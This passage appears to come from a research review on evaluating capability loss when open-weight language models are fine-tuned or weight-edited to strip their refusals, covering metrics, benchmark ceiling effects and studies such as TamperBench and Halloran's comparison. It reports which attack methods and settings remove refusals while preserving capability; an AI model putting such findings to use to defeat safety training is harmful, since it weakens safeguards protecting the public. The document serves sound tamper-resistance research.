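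A formula that uses only accuracy cannot detect a change that accuracy misses. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that each question is scored 0 or 1, so a steady rise in the probability of the right answer doesn't improve a model's score until that answer overtakes the others. Fine-tuning could likewise lower the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.40 without changing accuracy, as long as every other option remained below 0.40. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can catch some of this loss by recording the average probability of the right answer alongside accuracy.

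### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Some researchers combine capability and compliance in one number. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, multiply WMDP accuracy by compliance and call the product effective dangerous capability. Their safety gap is the increase in this product when the model's refusals are removed. On biology, most of the original Llama-3 models scored below 0.05. With refusals removed, larger models scored higher because accuracy rises with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

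The product of compliance and accuracy shows how much danger the refusals prevented, but it is a poor measure of capability regression because compliance changes much more than accuracy. If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the product rises about fifteenfold even when the model has lost a fifth of its accuracy.

The product also doesn't correct for guessing. A model that has lost all its knowledge but complies with 95% of requests would still get about 25% on WMDP by guessing. Its product would be 0.24, more than four times what most of the original Llama-3 models scored.

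The product leaves out some losses. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals barely changed accuracy on WMDP. But when they removed refusals by fine-tuning, an automated judge typically rated the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points lower, with smaller drops in larger models. This rating also covers only part of what an attacker would want. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, describes it as independent of whether the answers are true.

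The product of compliance and accuracy is easier to interpret when both are measured on the same questions. Nikolić and colleagues do this, so multiplying the share of questions the attacked model answers by its accuracy on those answers gives exactly the share of all questions it gets right. The product that Dombrowski and colleagues use has no such exact meaning, because they measure compliance and accuracy on different questions.

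### Tracking safety and capability during an attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, use a product to compare how well models withstand adversarial fine-tuning. They test each model at the start of an attack and then after every 100 training steps, up to step 500. Safety at step t is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on ARC, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on MMLU, an exam that covers many school and university subjects. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, adds up the product over an attack of T steps:

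TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

The published values are all below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently divide the integral by T, which turns it into an average.

Tracking the product throughout the attack shows when it falls, which a comparison of start and finish leaves out. Suppose the product falls from 0.40 to 0.10 for two models. For the first, it stays at 0.40 until step 400, while for the second it drops to 0.10 by step 100. Joining the measurements with straight lines gives an average of 0.37 for the first model and 0.13 for the second. The attacker needs far more training to break the first model.

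Across eleven models, the TRI ranged from 0.145 to 0.358. The lowest value was for a Llama 3 8B model with a defence called TAR, though the paper's text gives that model's TRI as 0.161. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, for a product of 0.19. The TAR model therefore answered fewer questions correctly than guessing would on both kinds of test, and its high safety score is probably due in large part to answers that the scoring software could not use.

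The low TRI rightly counts against the TAR model, but a model can also get a low TRI because it is more capable, since models that know more biology tend to know more about everything else. If a model scores 50% on all the tests, its product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it scores 80% on all of them, its product is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, although it may have lost nothing during the attack. This may partly explain why the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights scored 0.334 and the one with 4 billion scored 0.284. To measure capability regression from the same data, one would divide capability at each step by capability at step 0 and leave safety out.

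Small differences in TRI mean little. When Dahlgren and Muhamed changed only the batch size (the number of examples the model learns from at each step), the TRI of the undefended Llama 3.1 8B moved by 0.022. The best defended Llama model beat that model by only 0.005.

A broken model can look safe in TamperTest because it fails the biology questions, but it can look dangerous under a different safety measure. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then sent them 1,840 harmful requests. After training on ARC, whose answers are single letters, a Qwen model replied to many of the requests with a single character. Llama Guard, Meta's model for flagging unsafe content, classified many of these replies as unsafe. A measure that relied on Llama Guard would count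 the same damage as both a loss of capability and a loss of safety.

### Averages over several tests

An average over benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. If a model's score falls from 60% to 25% (chance) on one of four benchmarks and stays the same on the other three, the model has lost all of its above-chance performance on that benchmark, but its average falls by less than 9 points.

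*Badllama 3* (2024) gives a milder real case. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned to remove its refusals, its average score on shortened versions of six standard tests fell only from 66.2% to 64.6%. Its score on GSM8K fell by 8.3 points, but a 4.5-point rise on Winogrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about pronouns, offset much of that fall in the average. Llama 3 70B lost 0.7 points on average, but its GSM8K score fell from 91.6% to 87.0%, which means it made over 50% more mistakes. Scores on short tests are noisy, so some of these changes may be luck. Still, GSM8K was the only one of the six tests that required working through arithmetic, and a reader who saw only the averages would have had no reason to look into it.

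An average can also hide a loss outside mathematics. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), researchers removed a model's refusals by suppressing the internal signal associated with refusing. Scores on MMLU and on tests of sentence completion and instruction following moved by at most one point, but the TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points. The average of the four scores fell by at most about 2.5 points.

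The result also depends on whether the evaluator averages across tests before or after computing retention. Suppose a model stays at 90% on one test and falls from 20% to 10% on another. Its average score falls from 55% to 50%, a retention of 91%. Averaging the two tests' retentions, 100% and 50%, gives 75%. Dividing one average score by the other gives more weight to tests with high baselines, which are often the easy ones. Tests also have different chance levels, so the evaluator needs to correct each score for guessing before averaging.

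Using a single broad test doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues found that when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, its scores on four other tests, which included mathematics and coding, also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A drop in MMLU-Pro is therefore a fair warning sign of general damage, but these figures don't show how often a model loses ability in mathematics or coding while keeping its MMLU-Pro score.

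### What to report side by side

Every report should give the raw scores before and after fine-tuning for each test, along with the number of questions and the chance level. Readers can calculate every other measure from these, including ones the evaluator didn't think of. For multiple-choice tests, the most useful additions are the drop in points and above-chance retention. An entry might read: "ARC Challenge, 53.7% to 43.2%, down 10.5 points, 63% of the above-chance score retained." When the baseline is above 90%, the report should also include the error ratio.

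If there are several tests, the evaluator should report the average change, the largest fall and the test on which it happened. *PoisonForge* (2026) comes close. It compares 12 original models with their poisoned versions on three tests and reports an average change of 1.0 point and a largest change of 3.4 points, for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC Challenge. The average ignores the direction of each change, so gains can't cancel losses, and a separate count shows that 16 of the 36 scores rose slightly. Printing the full table is better still, as *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) does. Its table shows that a 0.2-point fall in one Llama 3.1 average combines a 1.6-point loss on GSM8K with small gains on three other tests.

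Compliance and safety scores should have their own columns. An evaluator can also add a product or an integral, as long as its components appear next to it and the report states what a model that guesses at random would score.

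## Deciding which fine-tuned model to report

The formulas for capability loss compare one original model with one fine-tuned copy, but an attack can produce many copies. The learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the length of training, the data and the training method all affect how harmful a copy becomes and how much capability it loses. An evaluator who tries several settings has to choose which model to report, and that choice can change the result more than the choice of formula.

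### One attack, many models

Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, compared two ways of training three small open models to comply with harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers ran the supervised attack at three learning rates. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where "harmful answers" is the share of StrongREJECT's requests that drew an answer an automated classifier judged unsafe:

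| Version | Harmful answers | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% |
| Supervised, lowest rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 70.8% | 57.1% |
| Supervised, middle rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
| Supervised, highest rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 45.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 57.1% |

The three supervised models were trained on the same data at different learning rates, and someone who tried only one rate could reach a different conclusion from someone who tried another. At the lowest rate, the attack does little damage but usually fails. At the middle rate, it usually works but cuts the model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, by 63%. A higher rate doesn't always do more damage. The GSM8K score fell most at the middle rate, while the MATH score fell most at the highest.

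Even with identical settings, fine-tuning can produce different models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, repeating each run with five random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%, although only the seed and the randomness in the models' answers differed. The study reports no capability scores, so it doesn't show whether capability varies as much.

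The amount of data also affects the result. When Hossain and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with a larger harmful dataset, the best StrongREJECT score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7, with similar MMLU-Pro accuracy. Because so many settings vary between papers, their results are hard to compare, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) points out in its survey of earlier attacks.

### Searching under a utility bound

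Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to replace hand-picked settings with a systematic search. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with defences already applied.

Each model underwent nine attacks. Two fine-tuned it on harmless text, to imitate a developer who accidentally weakens its refusals. Six used harmful data: full fine-tuning, LoRA, fine-tuning in another language, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with jailbreak prompts. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the request without changing its weights.

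For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings to find the highest StrongREJECT score, using earlier results to choose which settings to try next. Searching for the ninth attack's settings would have taken too much computing, so it ran with fixed settings.

The researchers then applied a utility bound, a limit on how much capability a fine-tuned model may lose and still count as a successful attack. They discarded every trial in which the MMLU-Pro score, measured on 560 questions, fell by more than 10% of the untampered model's score. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so its fine-tuned versions had to score at least 53.1%. Of the remaining trials, the researchers reported the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

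All 21 models failed this test. For each, at least one attack within the bound produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, and for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Full fine-tuning and LoRA averaged 0.82 and 0.81.

Some of the lower scores come from weaker models, not stronger refusals. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.84. The two refused at similar rates, but the smaller model gave worse answers. In a shorter search with one LoRA attack, larger models were no safer, with Qwen3-32B reaching 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reaching 0.93.

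A thorough search also changes how effective defences appear. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the score of a deliberately weakened attack on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues searched again with the full-strength attack, every defended model they tested this way reached at least 0.82.

Loosening the bound to 20% raised the reported harmfulness further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no bound, the search picked a Qwen3-8B model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%, because it had the highest StrongREJECT score of all the trials with full fine-tuning. Selecting for harmfulness alone can favour a badly damaged model, a problem Murphy and colleagues also found by reading their R1 model's answers.

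### What a 10% bound leaves out

Hossain and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker wants a model that is still capable, and that a limit on capability loss keeps the search from merely exploiting the harmfulness score. Both reasons support having a limit, but neither supports 10% in particular. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study of safety training, uses a stricter limit, carrying forward only models with a relative utility of at least 0.95. The right limit depends on the intended use. An attacker who wants abusive messages can tolerate a large loss, while one who needs help with a long technical project may be unable to tolerate even 10%.

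The Qwen2.5-7B results show how much the choice of limit can affect the reported harm. Under a 10% limit on MMLU-Pro loss, only the lowest learning rate passes, and the supervised attack gets harmful answers to 30.0% of requests. Under a 20% limit, the middle rate also passes, and the figure rises to 65.5%. The highest rate misses the 20% limit by about 0.02 points, but gives the highest figure, 68.1%, when there is no limit. A search with more trials would usually make these jumps smaller, but any limit excludes models that just miss it, however harmful they are.

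The choice of capability test matters just as much. The middle-rate model lost 13% of its MMLU-Pro score, so it passes a 20% bound on that test despite losing 63% on GSM8K. Ministral-8B, which Feng and colleagues also attacked, lost less on GSM8K than on the other tests. At the middle rate it lost 4% on GSM8K, 16% on MMLU-Pro and 20% on MATH, so it would pass a 10% bound on GSM8K but fail the same bound on either of the others. Although Hossain and colleagues found that large losses on MMLU-Pro usually come with losses elsewhere, it is safer to apply the bound separately to several tests, including at least one that requires multi-step reasoning.

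A relative bound also doesn't account for how capable the model was before the attack. For a defended model, TamperBench measures the drop from the defended version, which the defence may already have damaged. Llama 3 8B with the TAR defence scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% without it. A 10% bound allows a further loss of 1.8 points, or ten questions out of 560. For the two defences that left Llama models scoring worse than chance, the bound allows a loss of four or five questions. An attack on such a model can count as successful even though the attacked model is nearly useless. An evaluator can catch this by also comparing the attacked model with the original, undefended one.

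### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced the most harmful version of all three models, and no model lost more than 3% of its original score on any of the three tests. Supervised fine-tuning at the middle and highest learning rates lowered scores by between 4% and 63%. The two methods used similar amounts of computing. The gap remained with LoRA, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.8% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning and at most 49.6% after supervised fine-tuning.

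The researchers also rewrote WMDP questions so that each stated an openly malicious purpose. A model does well on these only if it both complies with the request and has the relevant knowledge. The original Qwen2.5-7B got 15.0% right, presumably because it refused most of them. Reinforcement learning raised this to 65.3%. The supervised versions scored 30.4%, 52.1% and 11.8%, from the lowest learning rate to the highest. The version that scored 11.8% had given harmful answers to 68.1% of the StrongREJECT requests, more than either of the other supervised versions.

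These results show that adversarial fine-tuning does not always damage a model. They are consistent with OpenAI's report that gpt-oss kept its benchmark performance after anti-refusal training, which, as Feng and colleagues note, also used reinforcement learning. A developer who tests only a supervised attack could therefore measure a large capability loss and wrongly assume that every attack would cause the same loss.

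Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always seriously damage a model's capability. Feng and colleagues describe a strict trade-off between harmfulness and capability, but they tried only three learning rates and used one random seed. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each attack and found supervised attacks that made models highly harmful but lowered their MMLU-Pro scores by at most 10%. The two studies used different models, data and harmfulness scores, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, part of the damage Feng and colleagues found probably comes from the settings they chose.

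The example answers used in fine-tuning may cause another part of the loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens more with supervised fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as mathematics and tool use. They then compared the best combinations of new skill and retained ability that each method achieved. Reinforcement learning taught the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses. But supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning when it used answers written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the result depends on the kind of answer the model learns from rather than on the training algorithm. Answers close to what the model would have written anyway seem to cause less loss.

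Shenfeld and colleagues measured this disturbance as KL divergence, which describes how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. In their language-model experiments, it accounted for 71% of the variation in how much the models forgot. Other studies found a weaker link. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger divergence often went with less forgetting on one of two datasets, though each comparison included only six models. KL divergence may help an evaluator decide which models to examine first, but it can't replace capability tests. All three studies trained models on harmless tasks, so the link could be different for adversarial fine-tuning.

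### Reporting a curve

An evaluator can report how harmfulness and capability change together instead of reporting a single model. To do this, the evaluator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during each training run and scores each one on both measures. On a graph of harmfulness against capability, the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures form a curve showing the most harm the attack achieved at each level of capability. Readers can then apply whatever utility bound suits their purpose.

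Zloczower and colleagues come close to this in their study of six defences. They used three learning rates, scored 21 checkpoints in every run, and put each defended model and an undefended copy through the same attack. In one run on the Zephyr model, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while average accuracy fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a relative drop of 13%. A 10% bound on that drop would exclude the final checkpoint, but an earlier one might pass and still be much more harmful than the original model. In the Qwen3 run where harmfulness peaked and then fell, the final score alone would understate how harmful the model became during training.

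A summary of the curve can include the highest harmfulness found with capability losses of up to 5%, 10% and 20%, and with no limit on the loss, along with the capability scores of the model behind each figure. It should also include the number of settings and seeds the evaluator tried, because a longer search tends to find a more harmful model, and an attack that looks weak after three trials may look strong after 40.

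### Choosing the checkpoint on separate data

If a decision requires a single model, the evaluator should choose it using one set of questions and requests, then test it on another. The highest of 40 scores is usually high partly through luck, and luck can also affect which models meet the utility bound. Suppose a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B would score 52% on an unlimited supply of MMLU-Pro questions, just below the cut-off of 53.1%. On a random sample of 560 questions, it would reach the cut-off about 30% of the time. If several trials produce models like this, at least one may well pass by chance.

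Both kinds of luck make the attack look better than it is, by overstating harmfulness and understating capability loss. Hossain and colleagues used the same scores to select their models and to report them, so their results probably have some of this bias. The bias is unlikely to overturn their main finding, because the harmfulness scores are so high and so many attacks succeeded. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own work. They measured capability with the same 600 questions they had used to help choose the settings for some of the defences.

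Separate data is easy to get for capability, because MMLU-Pro has thousands of questions beyond a sample of 560. For harmfulness, the final test should use new requests and preferably a different judge. Feng and colleagues tested on requests from outside their training collection. They also didn't use the model that had supplied the training scores as a judge, because a model trained on those scores can learn to get high scores for answers that people would not consider dangerous.

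Repeating the chosen settings with several new seeds shows how much the result depends on a lucky run. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs even though they take more compute, and suggest that five runs of one model can be more useful than single runs of five models. If the chosen model exceeds the utility bound on the final test, the evaluator should report that result, because picking another checkpoint would make the final test part of the selection.

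## Using ARC Challenge, and why easy tests understate the loss

ARC Challenge is a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Researchers often use it to check whether a fine-tuned model has kept its general ability. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) used it to judge how capable GPT-4 remained after malicious fine-tuning, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) includes it among its tests of ordinary ability. The questions are harmless, so refusals rarely lower the score. But strong models now answer nearly all of them correctly, so a model can lose a good deal of ability before its score falls much.

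### Where the questions come from

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, a collection of 7,787 science questions that examiners wrote for pupils aged about 8 to 13, most with four options. In one, pupils choose which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. The researchers put 2,590 questions in a Challenge set and the rest in an Easy set. Evaluators normally report scores on the Challenge set's 1,172 test questions.

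The Challenge set contains only questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched a large collection of web text for a sentence matching the question and one of its options. The other chose the option whose words appeared unusually often near the question's words. A question about what a barometer measures didn't qualify, because many web pages state that barometers measure air pressure. The mineral question qualified because "mineral" often appears near "hardness", which is a wrong answer.

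"Challenge" therefore means hard for two word-matching programs rather than for pupils. Questions for 13-year-olds make up about 41% of both the Challenge and Easy sets. The selection worked well in 2018, when none of the other systems that Clark and colleagues tried did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge set. The best scored 27.1%, compared with 25.0% for random choice. Most of these systems scored between 50% and 65% on the Easy set. But the selection has little to do with what is hard for a modern language model, which has learned much of the relevant science in pretraining.

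ARC Challenge is easy to confuse with ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), an unrelated set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In each puzzle, the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case, with as little need for acquired knowledge as possible. ARC-AGI stayed difficult for much longer than ARC Challenge. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original puzzles in December 2025 but 54.2% on their successor, ARC-AGI-2. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 97% of puzzles of the original kind. A report that gives an "ARC" score should name the benchmark in full.

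### Scoring by likelihood or by generated answer

Evaluators score ARC Challenge in two main ways. In likelihood scoring, the model receives the question without the options. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. In generated scoring, the model receives the options too and writes a letter, sometimes after reasoning. A hybrid method shows the options but compares the probabilities of the letters.

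Many ARC questions make little sense without their options. If a question asks which of these animals has the greatest mass, "puppy" is right when the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard but wrong when they include a horse. Borchmann (*In Case You Missed It*, 2024) used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimated that 31% of the Challenge set and 21% of the Easy set are like this. Showing the options raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on ARC Challenge from 64% to 93%, and Mistral 7B's from 54% to 75%.

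Developers have changed methods without announcing it. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B. Borchmann reran both models and worked out that Meta had left the answer options out of the older model's prompts but included them in the newer one's. With the options included for both, the scores were 79.6% and 91.3%, so two-thirds of the apparent improvement came from the change of method. This is another reason to rerun the original model instead of relying on its published score.

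Smaller choices also affect the score. Long options tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, so some evaluators adjust for length. For a small English-Nepali model called Arkios, this adjustment raised the score from 34.1% to 36.6%, and ten worked examples raised it to 41.6%. *Arkios* (2026) withdraws an earlier figure of 43.4%, which came from 500 of the questions, because nobody had recorded whether it included the adjustment. When a model reasons before it answers, a program has to find the answer in a long text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses both a strict and a flexible rule for this.

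### Where models score now

Capable models score near the maximum when they can see the answer options, so a stronger model can gain only a few more points. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini answered 98 of 100 questions correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 95, though both are the small, cheap models of their families. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B scored about 95% and Gemma-3-27B about 92%.

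Other recent results are far lower. *Think Twice* (2026) reports scores between 38% and 60% for pretrained open models without instruction training. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 40.4% on 500 questions, although it scored over 90% in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. The higher score shows that the model has the knowledge to answer most of the questions, so the difference must come from how the evaluators ran the test.

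ARC Challenge can be moderately hard or fairly easy for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the set-up. This model, a common target in studies of adversarial fine-tuning, has scored 54% with likelihood scoring, 77% on the 100 questions in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, and up to 85% elsewhere.

### The ceiling effect

A test has a ceiling effect when scores sit so close to the maximum that it registers little change in ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that shows how this happens:

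score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (a − d)))

Here a is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty, and s sets how steeply the score rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including ARC Challenge. On their scale, GPT-5 is about one unit above the original GPT-4, so one unit is a large difference.

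Suppose s is 1 and fine-tuning lowers a model's ability from 4 to 3. The same loss looks very different on tests of different difficulty:

| Test | Difficulty | Score before | Score after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 97% |
| Hard | 3.4 | 64.6% | 40.1% | 62% |
| Far too hard | 8 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 37% |

Scores fall by about 3 points on the easy test and about 24 on the hard test. From the easy test alone, a reader would conclude that the model was almost undamaged. The test that is far too hard has a floor effect. Its retention figure is low, but the drop would be only about two questions on a 200-question version.

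When s is 1, the slope of the curve at any score p is p × (1 − p). A loss of 0.1 units lowers the score by about 2.5 points for a model that scores 50%, but by less than 0.2 points for one that scores 98.2%. Guessing reduces the visible loss further. If both tests had four options and the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, the falls would shrink by a quarter, to about 2 points on the easy test and 18 on the hard one.

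The ceiling effect can seriously weaken a utility bound. With a bound of 10% on the easy test, the score may fall from 98.2% to 88.4%, a loss of almost two units of ability. The same loss would lower the model's score on the hard test from 64.6% to about 20%, so an attack could stay within the bound and still remove more than two-thirds of the model's score on difficult questions.

An evaluator can in principle undo the distortion by comparing log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of scores. When s is 1, the log-odds equal a − d, so the difficulty cancels and the fall is exactly 1 on all three tests. But the result, like the error ratio, is unreliable near the ceiling. On a 100-question test, a fall from 98 correct answers to 95 gives an estimated loss of 0.95 units, while a fall from 99 to 95 gives 1.65. Ho and colleagues also point out that mistakes in an answer key can hold scores below 100%.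 If 2% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%, and the log-odds no longer reflect ability.

A larger sample makes a loss easier to detect. Scores near the ceiling vary less by chance, so a fall from 98.2% to 95.3% on all 1,172 questions, about 34 more mistakes, is clearly more than luck. The same fall on 100 questions is about three more mistakes and could easily be chance. Detecting a given small loss of capability takes about 14 times as many questions when the model starts at 98.2% as when it starts at 50%. Running the full set takes little compute and is worth doing, but a real loss can still look trivial in the score.

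Many benchmarks now have this problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Saturation was less common in benchmarks with more questions and somewhat more common in older ones. But their measure covers only the best models. Someone fine-tuning a small model needs to know where that model scores, because a benchmark that can't rank the best models may still suit a smaller one.

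### What short factual questions leave out

The formula represents ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Fine-tuning can damage some abilities much more than others, and a test that doesn't use the damaged ones won't detect the loss, even if its scores are far below the maximum.

ARC Challenge mostly requires a model to recall a fact or two and draw a short inference. Long reasoning is more fragile, because each step depends on what the model has already written and one early mistake can ruin the rest. This may be why one of Feng and colleagues' supervised attacks hurt performance far more on GSM8K's multi-step problems than on MMLU-Pro. The model in the R1 case also lost its reasoning but still scored high on harmfulness.

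However, reasoning does not always fail first. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmful datasets. The average success rate of jailbreaks against the model rose from 18.8% to 42.5% with one dataset and 61.7% with the other. Its GSM8K score was 75.7% before fine-tuning and 75.5% and 76.6% afterwards, and its scores on ARC Easy and MMLU fell by at most 1.5 points. The researchers conclude that the model kept its general knowledge. None of these scores was near the ceiling, and GSM8K needs some reasoning, so this fine-tuning probably did little damage. But none of the tests requires much writing, so the results don't show whether the model could still produce a long, accurate document.

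Likelihood scoring doesn't require the model to write anything, so a model that loops endlessly or stops mid-sentence can get a normal score as long as it still gives the right option the highest probability. Requiring the model to generate a letter is only slightly more demanding. Evaluators have more evidence if they ask for written reasoning and keep it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes estimating a model's capability from its transcripts on a saturated benchmark, on the assumption that they still contain information the scores no longer provide.

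### Halloran's comparison of general and security tests

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on how far ARC Challenge can mislead. The study covers six open models, three trained to follow instructions and three reasoning models from the same families. Halloran removed each model's refusals in two ways. One was adversarial fine-tuning on mostly harmless data with a small share of harmful examples. The other was editing the weights, without training, to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing.

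Halloran then ran seven general tests: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU, three tests of everyday reasoning, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. The study scored ARC by likelihood. Halloran also ran two security tests. In AutoDAN-Turbo, the model has to write jailbreaks that work on another model, and Halloran ran it against a Llama model and a Qwen model. CyberSecEval 3 consists of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and a language model judges whether each response would help.

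These are the results before and after fine-tuning, in percent. The refusal rates are from StrongREJECT.

| Model | Refusals | ARC Challenge | MMLU | Jailbreaks against Llama | Jailbreaks against Qwen | Cyberattack help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.4 → 24.6 | 55.9 → 49.5 | 70.6 → 65.8 | 47.9 → 42.7 | 41.4 → 58.2 | 67.7 → 97.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 → 24.9 | 53.7 → 43.2 | 68.3 → 58.1 | 61.5 → 62.4 | 59.7 → 59.5 | 98.1 → 97.7 |
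| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 → 50.8 | 55.8 → 47.1 | 77.6 → 66.8 | 54.4 → 64.6 | 37.2 → 78.0 | 93.0 → 93.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.2 → 34.8 | 48.0 → 49.3 | 68.5 → 63.9 | 67.5 → 49.5 | 75.0 → 45.6 | 80.5 → 60.1 |
| R1 distillation (Llama 8B) | 45.4 → 21.7 | 40.3 → 37.6 | 54.0 → 48.4 | 64.6 → 35.2 | 62.5 → 35.4 | 92.7 → 88.1 |
| R1 distillation (Qwen 14B) | 39.3 → 28.8 | 50.4 → 46.3 | 73.3 → 63.6 | 56.8 → 59.1 | 47.7 → 50.8 | 59.0 → 82.3 |

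The most striking case is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose ARC Challenge score rose by 1.3 points after fine-tuning while its success on the security tests fell by between 25% and 39%. The rise amounts to about 15 questions and could well be chance. More refusals are unlikely to explain the drop, because the model's refusal rate on StrongREJECT fell by more than half. But StrongREJECT uses different requests, so this doesn't entirely rule out more refusals on the security tests.

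Halloran also tested the models on a harmless task, summarising city council meetings, and counted the summaries with factual errors. After fine-tuning, the share with errors rose from 38.7% to 69.3% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 54.7% to 96.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The task gives a model no reason to refuse, so the fine-tuned models had evidently become much worse at writing accurate summaries.

The ceiling effect cannot explain why ARC Challenge failed to detect the damage to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, because the model started at 48.0%, near the middle of the scale, where the formula predicts that a loss of ability will show most clearly. The likelier explanation is that picking a short option by its probability doesn't depend on the abilities that fine-tuning damaged. If so, a harder test in the same format could also miss the loss.

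Someone who used ARC Challenge to decide which of the two altered versions of Qwen3-4B-Thinking was more dangerous would also pick the wrong one. The version with edited weights scored 43.1%, down from 48.0%, so it looks more damaged than the fine-tuned one. But it did better than the original on all three security measures, with success rates of 77.5%, 88.5% and 81.9%. Averaging the seven general tests gives the same wrong order, with an average relative drop of 5.4% for the edited version and 2.8% for the fine-tuned one.

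Across all six models, fine-tuning lowered the general scores by an average of 13.4%, and weight editing lowered them by 2.2%. But editing doesn't reliably preserve or improve performance on security work. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) describes an earlier study of models working as security agents, in which removing refusals brought large gains in some model families and losses in others.

### Easy for which model, and scored how

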